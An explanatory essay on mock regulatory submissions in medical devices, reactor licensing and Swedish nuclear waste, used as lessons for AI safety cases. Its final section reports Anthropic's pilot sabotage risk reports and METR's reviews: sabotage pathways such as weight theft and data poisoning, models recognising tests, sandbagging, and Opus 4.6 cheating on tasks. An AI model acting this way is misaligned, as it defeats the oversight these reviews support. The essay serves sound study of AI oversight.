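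*Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study*, which describes a later trial of a real lead, explains how the simulation works. For each virtual patient, a computer randomly chooses the strength of the lead, how sharply it curves inside the body and how active the patient is. It then calculates when the lead would break. Repeating this for many virtual patients gives a predicted fracture rate for the group.

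Deciding how much the prediction should count is difficult. The MDIC group's method compares the simulation with the real patients in the trial, and the closer the match, the more virtual patients the researchers may add, up to a maximum they fix in advance. If the match is poor enough, they may add none. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* explains that the method treats errors in the two directions differently because predicting too many failures is preferable to predicting too few.

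In an invented example, a trial succeeds if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that fewer than 2.5 per cent of leads will fracture within two years. Before the trial, the researchers treat every possible fracture rate as equally likely. Their simulation predicts a rate of 1 per cent.

| Fractures in 300 real patients | Virtual patients added | Probability that the rate is below 2.5% | Result |
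|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 94% | Fails |
| 3 | 100, with 1 fracture | 97% | Succeeds |
| 6 | None, because the match is poor | 63% | Fails |
| 6 | 1,000, with 10 fractures, despite the poor match | Over 99% | Succeeds |

In the second row, the simulation allows a trial that was slightly too small to succeed. In the last row, it outweighs evidence that the lead breaks twice as often as the engineers expected. The method is meant to allow the first outcome and prevent the second.

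A company and a regulator could agree on all of this and still disagree about how close a match has to be, or how many virtual patients a perfect match should allow. A generous rule would let more unreliable leads through, while a strict one would save the company little. They can debate these standards of evidence before anyone enrolls a patient.

*Creation and application of virtual patient cohorts of heart models* calls the approach powerful because researchers who check the simulation against patients during the trial have less to prove about it beforehand. But that check covers only the length of the trial, so a simulation could match two years of results and be wrong about the tenth year, when many patients would still have the lead.

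### How the FDA reviewed the invented lead

The working group wrote a detailed protocol for a trial of an invented lead and sent it to the FDA as a pre-submission. A separate team of medical officers, engineers and statisticians at the agency's device centre reviewed the protocol and discussed it with the working group over several rounds. The exercise ran from 2015 to 2017. Kyle Myers, who directed the FDA division responsible for research on imaging, diagnostics and software reliability, describes the review in *Mock Submissions to FDA/CDRH* (2019).

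Separating the reviewers from the writers was better than having everybody develop the argument together, but the separation was incomplete. FDA scientists belonged to the working group, so the reviewers were assessing a method that some of their colleagues had helped create.

They found the work hard. The protocol combined a model of metal fatigue, an unfamiliar statistical method and a judgment about patients, so clinicians, statisticians and engineers had to collaborate. Myers warned that a review of this kind may need several face-to-face meetings, and that reviewers need long discussions with the sponsor just to discover what they have misunderstood. A mock safety case for a model like Heron would need at least as wide a range of expertise. The organisers of a one-day workshop on it should expect to spend much of the day on explanation.

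The FDA's comments led the working group to refine its method, and the reviewers had an early chance to think about the regulatory problems that simulations might cause. MDIC put the mock submission and the exchanges with the FDA online, and released the statistical code so other companies could try the method on their own trials.

The later trial of a real lead gives some evidence of a lasting effect. As a secondary objective, its researchers planned to use virtual patients to help estimate how many leads survived without a fracture. They had validated the model against records of two leads already used in patients, the Quattro and the Fidelis. Medtronic had stopped selling the Fidelis in 2007 after some of the leads fractured. From laboratory tests and images of patients with a similar lead, the model predicted that 99.8 per cent of the new leads would be intact after 24 months. The researchers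 planned to update this figure with images showing how the new lead bent inside some of the trial's patients.

A method that the FDA had first reviewed for an invented product therefore reached the design of a real trial. This is a more concrete result than anything the nuclear sandboxes have produced so far. The mock submission may not have been the cause, because the method had also appeared in a 2017 journal article and manufacturers had a strong financial reason to try it.

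Myers also credits the exercise with encouraging proposals from industry and reducing uncertainty about whether the FDA would accept the method. These are the judgments of an official at the agency that took part. MDIC reports that in 2017 FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb mentioned the mock review in a speech about using virtual patients to cut the time and cost of trials. Reviewers may find it awkward to reject a method that the head of their agency has publicly praised.

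### Protein tests with the FDA's comments attached

An earlier exercise shows more clearly how a mock submission can help people who had no part in it. In the late 2000s, researchers were developing tests that measured many proteins in a single sample, hoping to find signs of cancer. The FDA had no guidance on these tests. Measuring many proteins at once raises problems that measuring one doesn't, and laboratories were struggling to reproduce one another's results.

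The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the FDA brought academics and companies together for a workshop in October 2008. Two mock pre-submissions followed, one for a test based on mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and the other for an array that detects different forms of sugar-carrying proteins. According to Myers, the documents covered each test's intended use, equipment, chemicals and laboratory studies, and proposed how to evaluate it clinically and statistically.

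The researchers published the mock submissions in 2010 together with the FDA's comments. Other developers could read a specific argument, see what a reviewer thought was missing, and check whether the same criticism applied to their own tests. The published AI safety case sketches don't come with comments from a regulator.

The NCI acted as the sponsor, which eased concerns about conflicts of interest. If a company had written the documents, its competitors could have complained that the FDA was giving it free private advice. A public body such as AISI could play the same role for AI developers.

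However, the NCI chose to submit what it considered most mature. That was sensible for a first attempt, because reviewers would have learned little from a test that barely worked, but it also meant that they saw the technology at its best. Myers adds that the FDA division doing the review must consider it worth staff time, so a sceptical division is less likely to take part. An exercise with a willing sponsor, willing reviewers and a promising product is poor preparation for a real application in which the evidence is weak and the company is in a hurry.

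Organisers could reduce this problem by writing a second version with a serious flaw and sending it to a different team. If that team missed the flaw, the regulator would learn that its reviewers can overlook a flaw this serious, which it could not have learned from a strong submission.

### Three gene studies and a disagreement

Leighton, Brown and colleagues, who wrote *Workgroup Report* (2005), were FDA scientists and reviewers who wanted practice with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Drug companies and technology firms sent them mock submissions containing studies that were not part of any active application. The compounds and results were real, so the exercise involved no fictional product. The most informative disagreement in these submissions concerns a study of drugs in monkeys.

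In the monkey study, a company compared a new compound with two marketed drugs for abnormal blood fat levels. It ran one experiment for 4 days and another for 15, then analysed both together using principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of measurements to a few dimensions so that samples with similar gene activity appear close together on a chart. The new compound appeared to act like a high dose of one of the marketed drugs.

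The FDA group repeated the analysis and reached a different conclusion. Different people had processed the samples from the two experiments on different days, and the group thought these technical differences could hide the biological ones, so it examined the 15-day experiment separately. The new compound now appeared near the untreated animals and those on low doses. The company had also identified one untreated monkey as an outlier, but the group did not think it was one.

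Both sides had the same measurements, and the company itself had attributed the gap between the two experiments to technical factors. They disagreed about whether it was still reasonable to combine the experiments. Someone who read only the company's report would probably not have guessed how much depended on that choice. The group also noted that principal component analysis is subjective, and said that further types of analysis would have given the conclusions more support. The company later published some additional analyses.

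The reviewers could find this only because the company had sent its data in electronic form. In the real applications that Leighton and colleagues had seen, companies supplied gene studies on paper, and reviewers struggled to assess the drugs' effects. A regulator assessing Heron would likewise need the full records of the forty failed attacks to check whether the model was close to succeeding or had stopped attempting the attacks, because a score of zero doesn't show either.

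The other two submissions caused less argument. One concerned a cholesterol-lowering compound in rats. The company discussed a plan with the FDA group and sent it a draft before submitting the final version. The group judged the evidence sufficient to support the company's account of how the compound worked, though it had helped to shape the submission it was reviewing. It also decided that the company had supplied more detail about its laboratory and computer systems than most applications would need, and that a summary would generally be enough if the company could provide the rest on request.

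In the third, a company tested an antidepressant in rats and compared the animals' gene activity with a private database covering about 600 compounds. The comparison suggested that the drug might disturb the regulation of blood pressure or cause fatty material to build up in cells. The company gave the reviewers access to its database and trained them to use it. The reviewers accepted the gene patterns as a source of hypotheses but wanted further experiments to confirm the suspected harms. They also said that a company relying on a pattern that was not yet generally accepted would have to tell regulators which genes it included. An AI developer that relies on a private test of dangerous abilities should likewise expect regulators to ask what the test contains.

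These studies also allow a rare comparison of practice and real submissions. Leighton and colleagues found that some of the gene studies in real applications had too few animals, measured them at too few times or lacked basic checks on sample quality. The practice submissions had problems too, but in two of the three, reviewers were satisfied that the data supported the company's hypothesis. Companies that volunteer for an exercise have time to prepare and a reason to send good work, so a regulator that based its expectations on practice submissions alone would expect real ones to be better than they are.

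Much of what the FDA group learned was about format. It wanted gene results and ordinary toxicology in one integrated report, electronic files that reviewers could analyse, and a key linking each animal to its data. This advice would save time in every later review. But after three practice reviews, the group still listed how much data is needed to support a conclusion among the unsettled questions. Companies most want a regulator to answer that question, and doing so may take many more cases, including some failures.

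A university course offers a little evidence about what beginners learn from mock submissions. Since 2018, engineering students at the University of Rochester have written mock pre-submissions for their own inventions, and volunteers from the FDA and the device industry have reviewed them. In a survey of former students, nearly all respondents who had done the project agreed that it had clarified the FDA's processes for them. Nobody tested whether it had made them better at predicting a reviewer's objections. Knowing the process is useful to a newcomer, but Heron's developer would want to know the limit on sandbagging.

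### Mock applications for a new kind of review

The FDA has also used mock applications to test its own procedures. In May 2019 it asked for test cases from developers of software that is a medical device in its own right, as FDAnews' *FDA Calls for Mock SaMD Applications as Part of Test Plan* (2019) reported. It wanted companies that were planning real applications, either under the 510(k) procedure or as a De Novo request, the route for a new type of device with no equivalent on the market. The agency sought large and small companies, firms from outside the traditional device industry, and both low-risk and high-risk products.

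This selection was meant to be broader than the one in the protein exercise. The applications were part of the Pre-Cert pilot, in which the FDA looked at the software developer before the product. The idea was that a company with a good record of building and monitoring software might need a lighter review of each new device. But a careful company can still make a dangerous product, which is also a weakness of the company-wide frameworks that American states ask AI developers to publish.

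In its 2022 final report on the pilot, the FDA concluded that such a new approach would need a change in the law. Mock applications could help the agency decide what information to request, but could not give it the legal power to act on that information. The British nuclear regulators found no such obstacle in their goal-setting law. US officials could use mock cases to find out which legal powers they would need for frontier AI.

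The FDA may soon run more exercises on AI. Innolitics reports that the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 commits the agency to offering pilots and sandboxes in which companies can demonstrate what authorisation of a novel digital health device should require. The FDA would also develop its reviewers' expertise in generative AI and AI agents. Innolitics expects the first participants to shape the standards that later applicants have to meet, which is a good reason for companies to volunteer and for the FDA to invite some critics who have no product to sell.

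## Talks with nuclear regulators before an application

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor in the United States can get a formal ruling on part of its safety argument before it applies for a licence, which a medical device maker cannot get from an FDA pre-submission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, encourages early talks and expects them to shorten its reviews, but the record of individual reactors cannot show whether they do. There is better evidence from Sweden, where the company responsible for the country's nuclear waste wrote a full practice version of a safety case. Some of the people who had found faults in it later checked the real one.

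### From a plan to a ruling

Talks usually begin with a regulatory engagement plan, in which the company tells the NRC which documents it intends to send and when. The plan helps the NRC assign staff but does not commit the agency to any view of the reactor. Under the NRC's *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors*, a project becomes inactive after a year without contact.

A company that wants the NRC staff's opinion writes a white paper, which might describe an unusual safety feature and ask specific questions about it. The staff reply with observations in a letter, at a public meeting or both. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports*, these observations contain no regulatory findings and are not an official position, so the company cannot cite them later as approval. A typical review takes three or four months and 100 to 150 hours of work, and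 the company normally pays for those hours. The company can ask for more hours if it wants a more detailed answer.

A topical report gets a firmer answer. It must be complete and cover a single safety subject that the staff can judge separately from any application, such as a method for qualifying a new material. If the staff approve it, they issue a formal safety evaluation, usually with limits on how companies may use the result. A later application can cite the report, and the NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports* states that the staff will not review the subject again if the application meets all the conditions.

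Heron's developer could ask about its sandbagging check in a white paper, then write a topical report to have officials approve the method for later models too. But the approval would have conditions, perhaps on how the developer had trained the model. AI developers change their methods much faster than reactor designers do, so an approval that took a year to get might apply only to models the company no longer sold.

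The organisers of the first nuclear sandbox planned their workshops with Britain's generic design assessment in mind. This assessment covers a whole reactor design, and a vendor can ask for it before anyone has chosen a site. ONR and the environmental regulators examine the design in steps of increasing detail over several years. If they are satisfied, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a statement of design acceptability. Neither document permits construction, because the future operator still needs a site licence and environmental permits. The vendor gets a much broader answer than from a topical report, but has to develop most of the design to get it.

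### The promise of a faster review

*Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a draft paper by NRC staff, lists the benefits they expected from early talks. Companies would get a more predictable, cheaper and shorter review. The staff would know the design before the application arrived and could reuse safety evaluations they had already written. Both would hear early from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that reviews the staff's work, and the public would learn about the design sooner.

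To get the full benefit, a company had to submit topical reports on seven subjects, including its fuel, its quality assurance and its methods for analysing accidents. It also had to discuss other matters, such as any exemptions it wanted from the rules. In return, the staff would set a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one. The initial check that an application was complete could take as little as two weeks.

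This offer depended on the company answering questions on time and not changing the design much after the early talks. NRC managers and lawyers had not approved the draft, but the agency has since put guidance on early talks into an appendix to its instructions for reviewing advanced reactors.

The staff compared their proposal to licensing a reactor in stages, with some of the evaluation moved to the period before the application. This can shorten the review without shortening the total wait. For example, if early talks take two years and cut six months from the review, the company gains time only if it would have spent those two years on the design anyway.

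When a formal review has a deadline, the regulator's staff have more reason to settle difficult questions before it starts. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to limit decisions on new reactors to 18 months. As of September 2025, the NRC listed about 30 advanced reactor projects in early talks, including one from Oklo, whose first application the NRC had denied.

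### A refusal and an early finish

Oklo wanted to build a very small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. Before it applied in March 2020, it met with the NRC to discuss the reactor's core, risk analysis, security, radiation protection and several other subjects. The application still had large gaps. In June the NRC staff accepted it on unusual terms. They would spend five months getting information on four basic issues before scheduling the full review. Normally they would have listed the gaps and given Oklo up to about six months to fill them before accepting the application.

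Oklo and the staff never settled two of the four issues: the maximum credible accident, which is the worst accident Oklo considered believable, and the safety classification of equipment, which determines what has to meet the strictest standards. Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no equipment in the safety-related class to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The staff wanted to know how Oklo had reached that conclusion.

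NRC staff held meetings in August 2020, sent written questions in September and examined Oklo's internal documents in October. In December, Oklo asked them to pause. Oklo sent two topical reports on its methods in July 2021. The staff considered them too conceptual for anyone to repeat the analysis, and identified five gaps in one and three in the other. After three more meetings, Oklo revised both reports without adding anything the staff considered substantive. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it. It made no finding on whether Aurora was safe, and left Oklo free to apply again.

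According to the NRC's denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), the early talks had helped little because Oklo had not used the staff's feedback in its application and had changed the design after the talks. Although Oklo had taken part in a trial of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse, it based its application on a different method. The NRC had approved Oklo's description of its quality assurance programme, but the staff could not establish whether the programme applied to Aurora.

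This account comes from the NRC, which was a party to the dispute. Oklo told RadWaste Monitor that everybody had new things to learn because its application was the first that the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant.

Kairos Power had a much easier time with Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee. Its extensive early talks with the NRC began in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulators conclude Hermes safety review*. The company submitted its safety analysis in September 2021 and its environmental report in October, and the NRC accepted both on 29 November, according to the agency's *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes*. The NRC had allowed 21 months for the review, but its staff finished their safety evaluation in 18 and found no safety reason to refuse the permit.

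| | Oklo's Aurora | Kairos's Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Licence to build and operate | Permit to build |
| Application | March 2020 | September and October 2021 |
| Accepted | June 2020, on special terms | November 2021 |
| Safety review | Never reached the full review | Finished in June 2023, three months early |
| Decision | Denied in January 2022 | Permit granted in December 2023 |

The NRC issued the Hermes permit 25 months after accepting the application, according to Power Magazine. For Hermes 2, a second facility by the same company, Kairos, the staff finished their review nearly four months early and used about 60 per cent fewer resources than expected. The NRC (2024) credited insights from the first Kairos review. This suggests that staff work faster on a design they know, but they had learned about this one through a complete formal review, which involves far more work than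 a few white papers.

### Why the comparison proves little

Oklo applied for a licence that would have covered operation as well as construction, so its application had to contain a complete design. Kairos applied for a construction permit, for which the NRC accepts a less complete design because the company has to return for an operating licence. Kairos might have met the higher standard as well, but the Hermes review did not test that.

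Even among companies that ask for the same thing, the better prepared ones may be more likely to hold early talks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies apply and the talks have no effect. Fifty are well prepared and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other fifty succeed 30 per cent of the time. Forty of the well-prepared companies hold talks, compared with ten of the others.

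| | Well-prepared successes | Other successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 companies that held talks | 36 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 78% |
| 50 companies that did not | 9 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 42% |

Somebody who saw only the last column would conclude that talks nearly double a company's chances.

Developers' experience also suggests that preparation matters. *Licensing Efficiency Workshop* (White, 2023) summarises a meeting of reactor companies and public interest groups. Participants attributed many past delays to a lack of staff, information or disciplined project management at both the companies and the NRC. A company with these problems could hold many early meetings and still send a poor application. NRC staff did not take part, and White notes that their impressions of how well the process worked differed from the developers'.

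A better test would compare subjects within one application, so that the company's general competence is the same throughout. Researchers could count the questions the staff asked about subjects with an approved topical report and about subjects without one. Companies probably write topical reports about their hardest problems, so this comparison should understate how useful early talks are.

### Sweden's practice safety case

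The talks with Oklo and Kairos were about reactors the companies wanted to build, and neither company wrote a complete safety case for practice, but Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, did. SKB plans to seal spent fuel in copper canisters and bury them about 500 metres down in bedrock, inside a buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. It has to show that the yearly risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group is no more than one in a million, and its analysis covers the next million years.

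SKB's 1999 assessment, SR-97, covered three hypothetical sites, A-berg, B-berg and C-berg, whose geology was based on real places. The next one, SR-Can, used early data from Forsmark and Laxemar, the two sites SKB was then considering. SKB submitted it in November 2006, with a main report and nine supporting reports that came to almost 3,000 pages. No licence depended on it. SKB wanted a first analysis of safety at the two sites, feedback for its engineers and researchers, and a discussion with the authorities about how to interpret the regulations before it applied for a licence.

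Two authorities, SKI and SSI, reviewed SR-Can together a few months before they merged into the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM). Their review, *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can* (Dverstorp and Strömberg, 2008), was meant to tell SKB what they would expect in the real application. The authorities also used it as practice, assembling a group of outside experts and trying out their own computer models. Three international teams helped, and the authorities invited comments from the two municipalities and from environmental groups.

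The regulators approved of SKB's general method but found the quality assurance inadequate for a licence application. They wanted SKB to tie the properties it assumed for the canisters and clay more closely to its plans for making and testing them. They also asked for a fuller argument that nothing would leak early. Their main scientific objection was that SKB did not understand some critical processes well enough, especially erosion of the clay.

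During a future ice age, meltwater with very little salt could reach the repository. The clay would then break up into tiny particles, which the water could carry away through cracks in the rock. If enough clay disappeared, flowing groundwater would reach the copper, and sulphide in the water would corrode it faster. In SR-Can this sequence contributed most of the calculated risk, although SKB described its erosion model as very preliminary. The authorities asked whether erosion could begin much earlier, before any glacier arrived, and how it would affect the clay that fills the tunnels.

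### What changed in the real one

SKB divided the review into 341 numbered items and wrote a response to each. Hedin (2011), in *SKB's handling of the regulatory review of the safety assessment SR-Can*, sets them out beside the reviewers' text, which makes it possible to follow an objection from the practice case to the real one, called SR-Site. Many of the items are trivial, such as figures too small to read. Others led to new analysis:

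- *Erosion.* SKB developed a new model of how water carries the clay away. SR-Site includes erosion of the tunnel filling and accepts that some erosion happens outside ice ages. SKB also looked for an engineering solution, but had found no robust one by spring 2011.
- *Oxygen.* The authorities did not accept that SR-Can had ruled out oxygen from glacial meltwater reaching the canisters. SR-Site has improved modelling and a fuller account of the chemical reactions that would consume the oxygen.
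- *People.* SR-Can had not analysed what would happen if future generations abandoned the repository without sealing it. SR-Site does, and also calculates the radiation dose to a crew that drills into it by accident.

SKB rejected a few objections, including a complaint about a table of logarithms. The review also showed that the authorities' two sets of rules partly overlapped, and that the authorities needed to agree on what SKB should report. By 2011, SKB had raised this with SSM but had received no new guidance.

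SKB applied for a licence in March 2011, more than a year later than it had planned at the time of the 2008 review. In the main report on SR-Site, SKB wrote that the review of SR-Can had largely influenced the changes in its method. The review's influence on the erosion model is harder to establish, because SKB had identified the problem itself and begun a research project on it before the authorities finished their review. SKB would probably have improved the model anyway.

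The references in SKB's data report are better evidence. Baldwin and Hicks, two consultants who had audited SR-Can's data, examined SR-Site for SSM. In *Documentation and Traceability of Data in SKB's Safety Assessment SR-Site* (2012), they found that SKB had followed a recommendation from the earlier review and now often cited the exact section or table a figure came from. SKB had also made clearer where it used the data. These improvements are modest, but they match a specific request, and the consultants who confirmed them knew the practice version.

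The same consultants found that other problems remained. SKB had miscopied some numbers from one report to another. It had also revised its instructions for supplying data after publishing the data report, apparently to match what people had actually done. According to Hedin's list, all safety-relevant data pass quality checks through the data report, but Baldwin and Hicks found essential data missing from that report and could not always tell whether anyone had checked those data. They thought these errors were unlikely to affect the safety argument, but worried that so many simple mistakes might mean there were serious ones elsewhere.

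A list of responses to a mock safety case is therefore weak evidence that the developer has fixed the problems. If officials found that Heron's developer had ignored failed test runs, they would need to look at the next set of records themselves rather than rely on the developer's assurance that it had dealt with the matter.

SR-Site passed the stage at which Oklo failed. SSM decided that the application was complete and good enough for a detailed review. But by early 2014 SSM had sent SKB about 60 requests for further information, and a few of those about the canister called for new research (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014, *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*). Nobody knows how many requests SSM would have sent without the practice round.

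The canister remained the most difficult subject. SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* reports that in January 2018 SSM recommended that the government approve the repository, while the Land and Environment Court asked for more documentation on the copper canisters. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) write that the canisters' durability was the main concern in the court hearings and national consultations, and that one of the most debated questions was whether copper corrodes in water without oxygen. The 2008 review had already asked for more experiments on the canister, particularly on cracking under stress and slow deformation, but ten years of further work did not persuade everyone. The government approved the repository in 2022.

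The authorities' own preparation had mixed results. SSM started with a database of review issues based on its experience before the application, but found it too elaborate to use and replaced it with a simple system that marked issues red, yellow or green. The rehearsal also tested the science under easier administrative rules than the real review, because SSM could hire experts without competition during the practice period. Once the formal review began, Swedish law required competitive bidding, which brought in new people and ideas but slowed the work. This was a large change because outside experts provided almost half of SSM's review capacity.

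### Keeping the regulator independent

Officials who have spent years telling a company how to improve an argument may find it hard to reject the result. They may come to accept weaknesses that have become familiar, or feel that a refusal would reflect badly on their own advice. The company also explains its case in private meetings long before most critics have read it.

The NRC tries to limit this by refusing to act as a consultant. A company may not send it several approaches in a white paper and ask which one is best. Companies can partly avoid this rule by submitting one approach and revising it until the staff stop criticizing it, and by then the staff may have shaped the final version as much as if they had chosen it from a list.

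Openness is a second safeguard. The NRC publishes the white papers and topical reports that companies submit, except for commercially sensitive parts, and it can refuse to withhold a whole page when only a few numbers on it are secret. Critics can therefore read much of what a company proposed, whereas the FDA keeps pre-submissions confidential.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provides another check. It speaks only through published letters, according to its chair in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Design Center Licensing Subcommittee* (2022), and it reviewed Hermes before recommending the permit. But the staff also want the committee to examine topical reports early, so its members may have endorsed important parts of the argument before an application arrives.

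Before the application, the Swedish authorities declined to judge whether the repository was safe enough or to compare the two sites, and they said that their comments did not prejudge the later review. In the published report, they discussed objections from environmental groups, including those they disagreed with. SSM also applied strict impartiality rules when hiring outside experts for the formal review.

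Some of the same officials worked on the reviews of both SR-Can and the real application. Björn Dverstorp and Bo Strömberg managed the first and were still reporting on SSM's work on the second in 2014. ONR, by contrast, promised an independent team for any decision that followed its AI sandboxes. Continuity helps a company because it is less likely to face new expectations after meeting the old ones. But it also means that officials judge whether the company has answered their own objections, and they may pay less attention to problems they missed the first time.

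The court, which had not reviewed SR-Can, was harder to convince about the canisters than SSM was. SSM may have become too used to SKB's arguments, or it may have understood the evidence better after years of studying it. The two bodies also applied different laws, so their disagreement does not show which explanation is right.

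## Practice reports on real AI models and their outside reviews

SKB wrote its practice safety case about two real sites, so reviewers could dispute its data as well as its reasoning. Since 2025, Anthropic has written similar practice arguments about its own AI models, and outsiders have reviewed them. These reports are the closest comparison for mock safety cases about invented models. They suggest that reviewers need a real model to find factual errors and gaps in a company's safeguards. However, reviewers based many of their disagreements about reasoning on the published text alone, and they could have raised those about a fictional case too.

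### A rehearsal with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model passes a certain level of ability. The case must identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. No Anthropic model had reached that level of ability by October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice version of roughly this kind of case. It mainly covered Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. They wanted to learn early what makes these documents hard to write, find gaps in Anthropic's safety work, and try out a process for internal and external review.

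The report covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as misaligned autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It does not cover human misuse of the model. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They called the document a risk report because they were estimating the risk, not claiming that it fell below a preset limit.

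Without a risk limit, a developer and a reviewer can agree that the risk is "very low" and never say how low it has to be. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model would have to settle that question.

The work took about six months and produced roughly 60 pages. The team spent most of the last several months gathering information. They had to talk to hundreds of people to find out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom those people would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The organiser of an exercise about an invented company can instead assume an answer, such as that staff respond within an hour.

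### The argument that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it is not inclined to commit any, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt in time. People in the field call them arguments from capability, alignment and control.

Invented figures illustrate the plan's appeal. If each of the three arguments has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But if the model is in fact capable, and the company would stop only half of its attempts, the chance rises to 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in twenty.

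According to Bowman, none of the three arguments was strong enough for current models. The argument from capability had become dubious because an unmonitored model could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from alignment almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare failures in which something in a conversation pushed a model out of its normal character. He thought that people knew what a good argument from control would look like, but that no frontier developer had all the infrastructure to support one.

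The team instead listed nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. These included the model tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and interfering with decisions in a major government. The team then defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its safeguards, and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to show how those claims together implied that the risk was low. This approach was messier than the plan and depended on the list of pathways being complete enough, so the team kept revising the list.

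Anthropic had already published its ASL-4 sketches and, according to Bowman, had prepared detailed safety cases for a hypothetical future model in a couple of exercises. He said that working with a real deployment changed the team's focus "quite dramatically" because the team had to establish what security and what interpretability evidence the company actually had. One of his examples was a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking but that turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways.

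Bowman is judging his own company's project, and the comparison was uneven. The real report took six months and the help of hundreds of colleagues, and it came after years of hypothetical work. But a fictional case would never reveal the file permissions fault, since nobody invents a fault they have not thought of. A hypothetical case can help a developer design an argument, but the developer has to inspect its real systems to find out whether it has the safeguards that the argument assumes.

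Bowman and colleagues report that the drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats, and supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the pilot. The stress-testing team had the same information as the writers, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman said METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic.

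METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) takes the main claims one at a time. For each it asks whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. METR agreed that all nine pathways contributed little risk and that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It still had three significant objections:

- Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought Anthropic had then drawn conclusions about simple tasks, which the claim did not cover.
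- Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.
- For some pathways, mainly those involving safety research and training data, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions that sabotage would require.

METR also had nine minor objections. For instance, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging on general tests of ability. Anthropic thought a misaligned model would gain little from it, because the company gives more work and access to models that perform well. METR thought such a model could have reasons to appear weak. Heron's developer and regulator disagreed about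 the same thing, and neither Anthropic nor METR quantified it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant objections. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, though some objections in the final review were new.

The most important correction began with a checklist of the assumptions METR was relying on, each of which it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another item concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its reasoning is less reassuring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

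Anthropic had apparently believed its first answer. Careful reading would not have exposed the mistake, because the published argument was consistent with that answer. A regulator could use the same method with any developer. A mock safety case would be a good place to draft the checklist, because officials could work out which assumptions they need confirmed before they have a real company to ask.

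METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

### Opus 4.6 and the value of a second draft

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the conclusion that the risk is very low but not negligible, but is more critical of the argument than before. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

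METR also pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It cautioned that it had not used the same equipment or checks for both models. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but tests that missed one kind of misbehaviour might have missed others.

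Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR. Some answers made METR's review more favourable, and others made it less so. For example, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, and that people had then done a basic check of those. This reassured METR enough that it reduced a significant objection to a minor one.

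Separately, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the report had stated. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

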